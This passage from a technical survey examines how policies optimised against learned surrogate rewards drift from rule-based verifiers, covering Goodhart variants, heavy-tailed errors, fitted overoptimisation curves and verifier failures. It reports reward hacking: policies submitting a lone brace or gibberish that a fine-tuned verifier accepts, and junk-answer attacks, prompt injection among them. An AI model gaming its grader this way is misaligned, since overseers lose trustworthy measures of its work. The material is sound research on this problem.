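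If 0.1% of the base model's outputs on a hard prompt are correct and 1% are exploits, the ratio of exploits to correct answers stays at ten to one at every β. About 91% of the outputs that the surrogate accepts are therefore exploits. At β = 10, the surrogate's average score is above 0.99, but the rule's is 0.09.

The pass rate rose from 0.1% to 9%, so strictly speaking this isn't overoptimisation. It stopped at 9% because optimising a capped surrogate can raise the pass rate on a prompt only as far as the surrogate's precision on that prompt, the share of accepted outputs that really pass. Developers usually report precision as an average over many tasks, as Sun and colleagues did for SWE-World. Such an average can hide prompts where precision is close to zero. These are likely to be hard prompts, because correct outputs are so rare there that false positives can easily outnumber them.

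Training may do worse than the formula suggests, because the tilt treats each prompt separately while a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. If one exploit works on many prompts but each correct answer requires its own solution, reinforcing the exploit on one prompt could make it more likely on the others. A capped reward does not push the policy back towards correct answers.

A cap must also give the same score to every output that reaches it. Many surrogates produce a number between 0 and 1 by passing an unbounded score through a squashing function, which preserves the order of the outputs instead of creating ties. In best-of-N, an exploit at 0.999 still beats a correct answer at 0.95. Squashing helps under the tilt, where the exploit's advantage at β = 10 is only a factor of 1.6. A surrogate trained on pairs, like CodeScaler's, has no upper limit unless the developer adds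 one.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When the surrogate's score is unbounded, how badly it can mislead an optimiser depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, such as one where this probability falls like x^(−3), are heavy-tailed.

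If the surrogate's score is the true score plus an independent error, and the true score is standard normal, a surrogate score of 10 could come from an average output (true score 0) with an error of 10 or a better output (true score 1) with an error of 9. A true score of 1 is 0.61 times as likely as a true score of 0. If the error is also standard normal, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the better output is by far the more plausible explanation. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10. That is too little to offset the better output's rarity, so the average output is more plausible, and a very high surrogate score is mostly evidence of a very large error.

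Gui and colleagues prove that when true scores have an upper limit, the effect of increasing N in best-of-N selection depends on the tails of the error distribution. With independent normal errors, the true score approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the base model's average. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to that average, so the gains from selection disappear. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports an even stronger effect, a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring cases, when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true score's. The decline can require a large N to appear. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 draws, it was clear for t distributions with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom but absent with 30, although the theory predicts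 an eventual decline there too.

We might hope that a KL penalty would keep the policy away from extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that it need not. If the surrogate's scores are heavy-tailed under the base model, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average surrogate score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to 1/t, leaving everything else in proportion. This adds about 1 or more to the average score, because outputs that score at least t now appear with probability 1/t. If p is the base model's probability of exceeding t, the cost is roughly

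KL ≈ (1/t) · log( (1/t) / p ).

If the base model scores above t with probability p = t^(−3), a power-law tail, the policy's KL divergence from the base model is about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats at t = 1,000,000. In the second case, the policy behaves like the base model 999,999 times in a million and scores above t the other time, so its average score under the rule barely changes. With normally distributed scores, the divergence instead grows with t, from about 5 nats at t = 10 to 50 nats at t = 100. The tilt formula also fails for heavy-tailed scores, because its constant Z, the average of exp(βs) under the base model, is infinite at any β above zero, so there is no optimal policy to converge to.

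Training won't necessarily find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. They also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 samples from a chat model. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest scores on extremely improbable text. Using the best of these sequences for 1% of outputs would increase KL by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

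Heavy tails are also easy to prevent in a surrogate of a rule-based verifier, because a bounded reward can't have them. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can distort a reward whose true values are heavy-tailed, such as trading profits, but a pass/fail rule has no large values for clipping to distort. The exploits in the worked example are a harder problem. Their error is never more than 2, but they do damage because large errors tend to occur on failing outputs. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee for light-tailed errors requires the error to be independent of the true score, and they suspect that a lack of independence explains the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured.

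### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four forms of this breakdown, two of which require only selection on an imperfect measure.

In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. In the jointly Gaussian case, for example, the selected outputs are worse than their scores suggest, but they keep improving as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues derive the same result for a normally distributed true score with independent normal noise, where the true score rises by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each point of surrogate score. The true score eventually fell in their experiments, so they concluded that this kind of noise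 couldn't be the whole explanation.

In the extremal form, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two routes to this. A learned measure may be too simple, and accurate only near the data that someone fitted it on, like a straight line through a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. Gao and colleagues blame the extremal form for most of the decline they saw. They give the example of a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get long enough. (The other two forms, causal and adversarial Goodhart, involve someone's intervention changing the relationship, or another agent with different goals exploiting the measure.)

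Our other cases fit the regressional and extremal forms less neatly. Heavy-tailed error is regressional in structure, because the score is the goal plus noise, but it can eliminate all the benefit of selection, so regressional error isn't always harmless. The uncapped exploits behave like the extremal form even though the base model already produces them, because they are too rare to affect the correlation until optimisation makes them common. With the cap, optimisation never lowers the pass rate on a given prompt, as in the regressional form. But a developer who checks the surrogate on easy prompts and then trains on hard ones has moved to a region where a high score means something different.

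*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and treats the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The regressional form can be corrected simply by discounting the score. If the surrogate's and the rule's scores are jointly Gaussian, a developer who knows that their correlation ρ is 0.9 can multiply every standardised surrogate score by 0.9 and get an unbiased prediction of the rule's score, even for the most extreme output. The exploits' scores also need correcting, from 2 down to 0, but the surrogate appears to need no correction in the 82% of audits that contain no exploit.

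## How does the rule's score change as optimisation against the surrogate increases?

The measured curves have two main shapes. In some experiments, the rule's score rises and then falls while the surrogate's score keeps climbing. In others, the rule's score rises more and more slowly or levels off.

### Two early cases with labels from a program

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used 8,500 grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a language model and marked each right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a second language model, the surrogate, to predict those marks, then used it for best-of-N selection on new problems.

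With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose until the search reached 400 solutions per problem, then started to fall. By the best-of-N formula, 400 draws correspond to a KL divergence of only 5.0 nats. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the surrogate rates highly, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit of searching more. At 100 solutions per problem, before the decline, the 6-billion-parameter system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once.

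They also let several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Counting the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions, and counting about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. Voting presumably helps because a single overrated solution can no longer decide the result.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine video games on a learned reward instead of the game score. In most of their experiments, a program compared two clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and labelled the one with the higher game reward as preferred. A reward network learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons while the agent trained on the network's output. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch.

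The frozen network did not give significantly better results in any game than a network that kept learning alongside the agent. Its results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score plummeted.

These networks would have passed a reasonable check, because the predicted reward generally tracked the real one well over stretches of 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues think the agents exploited this imprecise timing. For example, a network might give its reward just before the agent picks up a key. In normal play the totals agree, because the agent then takes the key. But an agent that steps back and forth in front of the key could collect the reward repeatedly without ever scoring.

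Comparisons also leave out how much two clips' rewards differ. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. The network can learn the difference only indirectly, from other pairs that include clips with rewards in between.

### Fitted curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the true score. That score came from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, so the curves describe how one network drifts from another. The surrogates had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and in the main experiments each learned from 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered general instructions.

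Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and let R be the gold score, shifted so that the base model averages 0. The fitted curves are

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In both formulas, the score rises faster at first when a is larger, and the gain erodes sooner when b is larger.

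Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for best-of-N, R peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). R returns to zero, the base model's level, at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N is 0.90 with 10 draws, 1.25 with 1,000 and 1.16 with 60,000. It peaks near 1,400 draws, but the curve is so flat there that a developer who overshoots loses little. Returning to the base model's level would take about 200 billion draws, so with a surrogate like this, best-of-N wastes a great deal of compute long before it makes the output worse than an ordinary sample.

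Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the new results followed the curve. The surrogate's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula fitted it well. If we call its slope c, the gap between the two scores under best-of-N is roughly (c − a)d + b·d², so it widens faster as optimisation continues.

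Larger surrogates have a smaller b under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depends on the surrogate's size, so size affects the peak mainly through b. The effect can be large because the peak's location depends exponentially on 1/b. With a = 1, reducing b from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from 7 nats to 55 and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 2.5.

Some other changes made less difference than one might expect:

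- **A larger policy.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between surrogate and gold was almost the same too.
- **A KL penalty.** Adding one to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It raised the surrogate's score at a given KL without any measurable improvement in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.
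- **The choice of method.** When they plotted the gold score against the surrogate's score instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap at first and then reached a higher peak.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less orderly. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy's best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its gold score was −0.34 although the surrogate rated it far higher than the sponge. With 30,000 draws the surrogate chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated even above the sponge, at 0.55. (The gold model's own judgement is questionable here, which is one drawback of using a network as the standard.)

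Later work with a learned gold standard found similar declines. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a story-writing policy on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

### The amount of training data

Gao and colleagues found that training surrogates on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but a and b did not vary cleanly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much fresh data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't help.

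*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies the missing relationship. It proves that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms in the minimum have separate origins. A policy with a small KL budget can't concentrate on the best outputs even if the developer knows which they are. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, so a developer can at best find the highest-scoring of those, whose expected lead over the average grows only like the square root of a logarithm.

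The bound suggests stopping once K reaches roughly log(pM), because more optimisation pressure can't raise the guaranteed ceiling beyond that point and risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so the number of draws worth making grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many draws, which adds about 2.3 nats to K.

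In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard, and the surrogates had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The surrogates learned from M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and selected from N answers per prompt, with N up to 8,192. For each M, the researchers recorded the highest gold score at any N. For the smallest surrogate, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns, because increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

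The exact form is less certain than the fit suggests. A line in log M also explained 99.0% of the variation, and although paired tests favoured √(log M) for the larger surrogates, they couldn't separate the two forms for the smallest. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so at 600 comparisons the surrogate was trained on only two prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

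The theory also treats outputs' true scores as independent of each other, so a label carries no information about outputs outside the dataset. A surrogate that learned to trace what a program does could score programs unlike any in its training data, and the bound would not apply to it. The logarithm is therefore a reasonable expectation for a surrogate of a rule-based verifier if the surrogate relies on resemblance to examples, but it doesn't limit what such a network could learn.

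### Program synthesis with execution as the rule

Reddy and Karmakar compute the true score by running programs instead of using a gold network. In their smaller test bed, a program is a sequence of one to six operations on an integer (add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate or square), so there are only about 56,000 possible programs. Each task has a hidden target program of four operations, and a candidate's true score is the share of eight test inputs on which its output matches the target's.

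For each task, they fitted a surrogate to the true scores of 1,000 random programs. The surrogate was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Its inputs were the program's length and the counts of each operation and each adjacent pair of operations.

It is easy to construct an error that this surrogate can't avoid. Compare these two programs:

- add 1, double, add 1, add 1, which computes 2x + 4
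- add 1, add 1, double, add 1, which computes 2x + 5

Both programs have four operations, three of them "add 1", and contain the same three adjacent pairs in a different order, so the surrogate must give them the same score. If the target is 2x + 4, the first program passes every test and the second passes none.

A random program had an average true score of 0.079, or fewer than one match in eight. When Reddy and Karmakar drew 2,048 programs and selected by execution, the average rose to 0.831. When they selected by the surrogate instead, the true score peaked near 512 draws, then fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the surrogate's score kept rising. The following shows the true score under surrogate selection divided by the true score under execution selection.

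| Draws | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's result as a share of execution's | 100% | 64% | 40% | 31% | 13% |

Most of the shortfall in this table appears before the score starts to fall. At 512 draws, the surrogate's selections were near their best but scored less than a third of what selecting by execution would have achieved. At 2,048 draws, the selected programs were still slightly better than random ones. That average covers only 60 programs, one for each task, so the size of the final drop is uncertain.

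Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment in a larger domain with ten operations, programs of up to ten steps and about ten billion possible programs. One of their preregistered predictions was that the ridge surrogate would collapse again, but it levelled off instead. The true score of its selections peaked at 0.191 with 256 draws and was 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

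A stronger surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees with 359 input features, had a correlation of about 0.77 with the true score, compared with 0.50 for the ridge regression. Its selections kept improving up to 4,096 draws, where they reached 0.357, but as a share of execution's score they fell from 94% to 59%.

The registered test for a decline with the stronger surrogate was faulty because it compared the final score with the highest of 13 noisy measurements. The highest of many noisy measurements is usually inflated by luck, so the test would have detected a "decline" even in a curve that always rises. The same problem applies to every curve of this kind. A safer test compares the scores at two values of N fixed in advance.

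Both domains make scoring easier for the surrogate, because each task had its own surrogate with its own labelled programs. A surrogate for real coding problems has to score solutions to problems it was not fitted on. Reddy and Karmakar fitted surrogates to human-written Python programs from one set of problems and tested them on another. The surrogate that used surface features achieved 32.5% of execution's score with 4 candidates and 1.6% with 256. The stronger decision-tree surrogate reached only 5.2%.

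### Reinforcement learning against a frozen surrogate

Reddy and Karmakar also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. They used GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, with eight answers per group and a small KL penalty. The reward came from a ridge regression on features of the code's text and structure. They fitted the regression to 1,600 executed samples from the base model, then froze it. They also ran the real tests on every answer, but only to record the results.

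Over 400 steps, the surrogate's average score rose from 0.442 to 0.615, while the executed score rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. By the end, the policy was writing degenerate answers of about 17 tokens. With the same surrogate refitted on executed answers during training, the executed score ended at 0.397 and answers stayed at about 44 tokens.

The fall from 0.617 to 0.063 somewhat overstates the surrogate's effect. Another run, which used the test results as the reward, also fell well below its peak, from 0.687 to 0.460. Part of that drop is probably due to measuring from the highest point of a noisy curve. Comparing the two runs' final scores avoids this problem, and the difference between 0.063 and 0.460 is still very large. Each figure comes from one training run, though, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

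The policy's executed score also seems to have ended far below where it started. A ridge regression normally reproduces the average of its training labels, so the surrogate's opening score of 0.442 suggests that the base model's executed score was about the same. The short answers may help explain the drop, because a linear surrogate cannot represent "shorter is better up to a point". If shorter code passed more often among the base model's samples, the surrogate would keep raising its score as answers shrank, even after they became too short to work.

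A stronger network can avoid most of this damage on the same benchmark. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on verdicts from language-model judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers that passed the real tests peaked early and then declined as the judge's reward rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from training on the tests themselves. Each judge was used in only one run. The judge's reward came from training problems and the test results came from validation problems, so the curves don't measure the gap on identical outputs.

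### Why some curves fall and others only flatten

For pass/fail rules, a best-of-N curve typically takes one of four shapes, including the rise and fall that Yano and colleagues derive. The start of the curve depends on whether a random correct output outscores a random incorrect one on the surrogate more than half the time, and the end depends on whether correct or incorrect outputs get the highest surrogate scores.

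| | Correct outputs supply the highest scores | Incorrect outputs supply the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct usually outscores incorrect** | Accuracy rises throughout | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| **Incorrect usually outscores correct** | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls throughout |

An ordinary accuracy check on pairs of outputs shows only which row of the table a surrogate belongs in. The maths surrogate of Cobbe and colleagues seems to belong in the upper right cell, since drawing more samples improved results up to 400 samples and worsened them after that.

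Even in the upper left cell, selecting by the surrogate improves much more slowly with extra draws than selecting by the rule. Selecting by the rule fails only if no draw is correct, so doubling the number of draws squares the chance of failure. If 10% of outputs are correct, that chance is 0.5% with 50 draws and 0.003% with 100. Yano and colleagues show that when the surrogate's scores follow bell curves, its failure rate falls roughly as a power of the number of draws, so doubling the draws divides it by only a modest factor. A curve can therefore flatten even if there are no exploits at the top of the surrogate's ranking.

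The results in the two program-synthesis domains may differ because the search covers a much larger share of one than the other. In the smaller domain, 2,048 draws can include almost 4% of all possible programs, so the search comes close to the surrogate's maximum score. In the larger one, 4,096 draws cover less than a millionth of the possible programs, and the ones that the ridge surrogate overrates most may never have appeared. If so, a larger or more directed search could turn the plateau into a decline, but Reddy and Karmakar did not test best-of-N beyond 4,096.

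Directed search changes a program one operation at a time and keeps changes that raise the surrogate's score. In the smaller domain, it reached the surrogate's maximum score within about 15 steps. No further change could raise that score, so the true score stayed at 0.178 for the rest of the 250 steps. The same search reached a true score of 0.869 when guided by execution instead of the surrogate.

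Reinforcement learning has no such stopping point if the policy can keep finding outputs with higher scores. Best-of-N always draws from the unchanged base model, so an output that the base model produces once in a million samples stays that rare. A reinforcement learning update can make such an output more common in the next batch, where the surrogate can reward it again. That may be how the 17-token answers became dominant, although Reddy and Karmakar did not compare against best-of-N with the same surrogate.

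How far a curve can fall also depends on where it starts. The formulas of Gao and colleagues have no lower limit, but a pass rate can't go below zero. In the smaller synthesis domain, the base score was 0.079, so even a surrogate that always chose the worst program could score at most 0.079 below random sampling. The language model on MBPP started at around 0.44, so its score could fall much further.

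## When the surrogate and the rule disagree, which one is right?

So far, every disagreement with the rule has counted as the surrogate's error. That is the right way to measure drift, but rules can also be wrong. When the two scores diverge, a developer needs to know whether the policy is exploiting the surrogate or producing good work that the rule rejects.

If both scorers give pass/fail verdicts, there are four kinds of disagreement, depending on which scorer accepted the output and whether the output is right. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) asked language models for answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. They compared each answer with a reference using both math-verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equal, and o3, a language model from OpenAI. Two people then judged a sample of 200 disagreements, 100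 in each direction, and agreed on 168. The precision and recall reported for those 168 cases imply the following counts for the four kinds, with o3 as the surrogate.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate accepts, rule rejects** | Rule false negative: 70 | Surrogate false positive: 5 |
| **Surrogate rejects, rule accepts** | Surrogate false negative: 5 | Rule false positive: 88 |

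The model was right in 158 of the 168 cases, or 94%. The program often failed on trivial differences in notation. For example, it rejected −4in when the reference answer was −4ni.

The 94% leaves out the 32 cases on which the two people disagreed or at least one of them didn't know. If o3 had been wrong on all of those, its share would drop to 79%, still far ahead of the program. The counts don't show how common each kind of error is, because the sample took equal numbers from both directions. They also describe answers from models that had never trained against o3, and training against a judge can change which scorer is usually right.

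### A verifier that failed once a policy trained on it

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, followed this change through training runs. They first tested three rule-based programs for checking maths answers, using GPT-4o's judgement as the standard. On 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). About 99% or more of the answers each program accepted were right. But the simplest program, which mostly matches strings, accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and the best accepted 93%. The programs typically missed right answers written in a different form from the reference, such as 45° instead of π/4. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, so this problem may grow as policies improve.

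Huang and colleagues then added a language model as a second check. The rule marks every answer first, and the model checks only those the rule rejects. The two can therefore disagree only when the model accepts an answer the rule rejected, which means either the rule missed a right answer or the model accepted a wrong one.

The model's precision on answers the rule rejected is the share of disagreements in which the model is right. Before fine-tuning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right in about 68% of these disagreements, although only about one in six of the rejected answers was correct. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. Its precision rose to 73%, and the share of wrongly rejected answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

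Each verifier supplied the reward for training a policy with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The best checkpoint averaged 55.0 on six maths benchmarks with the rule alone and 57.3 with the model, without fine-tuning, as a second check. With the fine-tuned model, the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6, and the run later collapsed.

To find out what had gone wrong, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint, had the policy answer them, and had GPT-4o mark the answers. With that sample size, the standard error of the pass rate is at most 1.6 points. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks for about 450 iterations, then rose sharply, while GPT-4o's marks did not rise with it. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted as correct.

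In this case, the rule was clearly right. An opening brace is obviously not the answer to a maths problem, even without GPT-4o to judge it, and the rule rejected it every time. The learned verifier, which was right in 73% of disagreements on ordinary answers, was wrong in nearly all of the new ones.

The same result appeared on two other datasets. With the same fine-tuned verifier, the training reward diverged after about 400 steps on a second set of maths problems and after about 200 on a set of general science questions. The policy trained on the science questions scored at best 35.9 on a hard science benchmark, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training. Training with the rule alone had raised the score to 41.4.

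### Why the better-tested verifier was easier to exploit

The static test contained only genuine attempts, mostly good ones, so it couldn't show how a verifier treats a lone brace. It also exaggerated the difference between the two systems that Huang and colleagues used in training. The rule handles most answers by itself, so the two complete hybrids scored almost the same on ordinary answers to problems from the training dataset. The hybrid with the untrained model had 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall, and the one with the fine-tuned model had 98.3% and 97.3%. A developer would have had no reason to expect one system to work and the other to collapse.

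Huang and colleagues then attacked the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of junk answer on 471 problems. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for some of these kinds.

| Attack | Untrained, 1.5 billion | Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion | xVerify, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefix | 21.7 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Empty symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt injection | 5.3 | 16.1 | 0.4 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 |

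Fine-tuning made the model easier to fool with most of these patterns, but harder to fool with gibberish. It may have become easier to fool because the fine-tuning answers were all real attempts by a capable model, which gave the verifier no practice at rejecting nonsense. The fine-tuning also aimed at shorter reasoning, which may have removed some of the verifier's checks. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The untrained verifier accepted empty symbols nearly a quarter of the time, yet its single training run didn't collapse, so the attack rates alone don't explain the collapse.

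A moderate attack rate is enough for reinforcement learning to find an exploit. The policy wrote eight answers per question. If seven real attempts fail and the verifier accepts the eighth answer, a lone brace, DeepSeek-R1's formula gives the brace an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt −0.38. The same brace can also succeed on other questions, so each success makes the policy more likely to write it on every question.

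However, a verifier can be both accurate on a static test and hard to fool. xVerify was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on the static test, with 90% precision and 78% recall, and hardly any attack fooled it. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it as the second check, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. In the Aletheia experiments, by contrast, long reasoning made surrogates of test suites much more accurate on near-correct code. Reasoning may help a verifier with genuine attempts that are difficult to judge, but it may also make the verifier easier to fool with nonsense.

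None of these verifiers learned from the rule's verdicts. The fine-tuned one learned from GPT-4o's, so that it would accept answers the rule had missed. The collapse shows how a learned verifier can fail under training, but it doesn't measure how far a copy of the rule would drift.

### Three judges for computer-use agents

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark whose rules check whether an agent has completed its task. A model-based judge supplied the reward for every training attempt, and OSWorld's rule scored the same attempts only for the record.

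They compared their own judge, SeekJudge, with two existing ones, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table shows how pass rates changed over 75 training steps for one policy (Qwen3-VL-8B), averaged over three groups of tasks. The last column shows the share of held-out test tasks that the trained policy completed according to the rule.

| Reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rule's pass rate | Rise the rule didn't confirm | Test success |
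|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge started out stricter than the rule, passing 7.4 points fewer attempts, and ended up passing 17.7 points more. This 25-point shift looks like a clear case of exploitation, in which the judge passes more bad work, but some of it could be good work that the rule wrongly rejects. Comparing pass rates also misses disagreements that cancel out. If 20% of attempts pass only the judge and another 20% pass only the rule, the pass rates are equal even though the two scorers disagree on 40% of attempts.

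OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but the difference between its policy's test score and that of CUAJudge's policy was within the noise. OS-Themis's pass rate was 16.9 points below the rule's at the start and 13.9 points below at the end. A judge that drifts very little can still train a policy poorly, for example by failing to reward successful attempts.

SeekJudge's result is the most surprising, because policies trained with it beat those trained with the rule on the rule-based test. Averaged over two policy models and the three groups of tasks, their test success was 3.3 points higher (standard error 1.15). Most of this gain came from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, where the lead was 5.1 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the only policy whose drift Wan and colleagues report, the lead was 1.5 points, which is within the noise.

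The rule-trained policies still scored higher on the training tasks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rule passed 56.2% of the rule-trained policy's training attempts and 48.9% of the SeekJudge-trained policy's. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so the rule-trained policy may have learned what satisfies the checks on those particular tasks.

SeekJudge also grades the whole attempt instead of only passing or failing it, and adds a smaller reward term for the quality of individual steps. Wan and colleagues tested the effect of this by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on presentation-editing tasks with several versions of the reward. Test success was 30.4% with the rule, 35.9% with SeekJudge reduced to pass or fail, and 38.8% with the full reward. The graded score without the step term gave 33.6%, so a finer scale didn't help by itself. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of almost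 3 points, so the order of the three SeekJudge versions could easily be chance.

None of the three judges learned by copying OSWorld's rule. SeekJudge learned mainly from the outputs of larger models, guided by about 20 trajectories that a person had labelled. Only its last stage, a small regressor that turns five ratings into one score, learned from the rule's verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies. When Wan and colleagues replaced this regressor with one fitted on other benchmarks, test success on the presentation tasks was 36.5%, still 6.1 points higher than with the rule.

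This independence limits what we can conclude about surrogates from the experiment. An independent judge can recognise a valid solution that the rule wasn't written to accept, but when a surrogate trained on the rule's verdicts does the same, training counts it as an error. If such a surrogate is more accurate than its rule, the advantage has to come from something other than independence.

### How a copy can improve on its rule

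*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) offers one explanation for why a surrogate can be a better reward than the rule it imitates. Its training set had about 40,000 maths and coding prompts. The coding prompts came with test cases, but some had too few to cover the problem, so a pass or fail was a noisy signal. The developers instead trained a reward model on the test results and used its output as the reward. On in-house LeetCode problems, the resulting policy clearly outperformed one trained on the raw results. The comparison is a chart of a single model's training, and the company later returned to rules for the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1. But more recent results also favour surrogates. CodeScaler's surrogate outperformed the tests that supplied its labels, and Shum and colleagues report a gain over execution-based reward with SWE-RM.

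A surrogate can correct its rule because it learns from many problems at once. Suppose the boundary mistake in `count_passes`, where `>` replaces `>=`, is easy to make on 100 problems, and 80 of the 100 test suites check the boundary. Programs with the mistake then fail on 80 problems and pass on 20. A surrogate that can detect the mistake but has no access to the tests minimises its squared error by scoring all of these programs 0.2. That low score is correct on the 20 problems with weak tests, where the rule wrongly passes the programs.

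The same averaging makes the surrogate less accurate than the rule if most of the test suites are weak. If only 30 of the 100 suites check the boundary, the surrogate gives a score of 0.7 to every program with the boundary mistake. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts all 100 wrong programs, while the rule accepted 70. Averaging applies the rule's usual verdict on a kind of output to every output of that kind, so it corrects the rule's errors only when they are occasional and spreads them when they are common.

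The surrogate also has to recognise the mistake, and near-correct programs are exactly where the surrogates in the Aletheia experiments were weakest.

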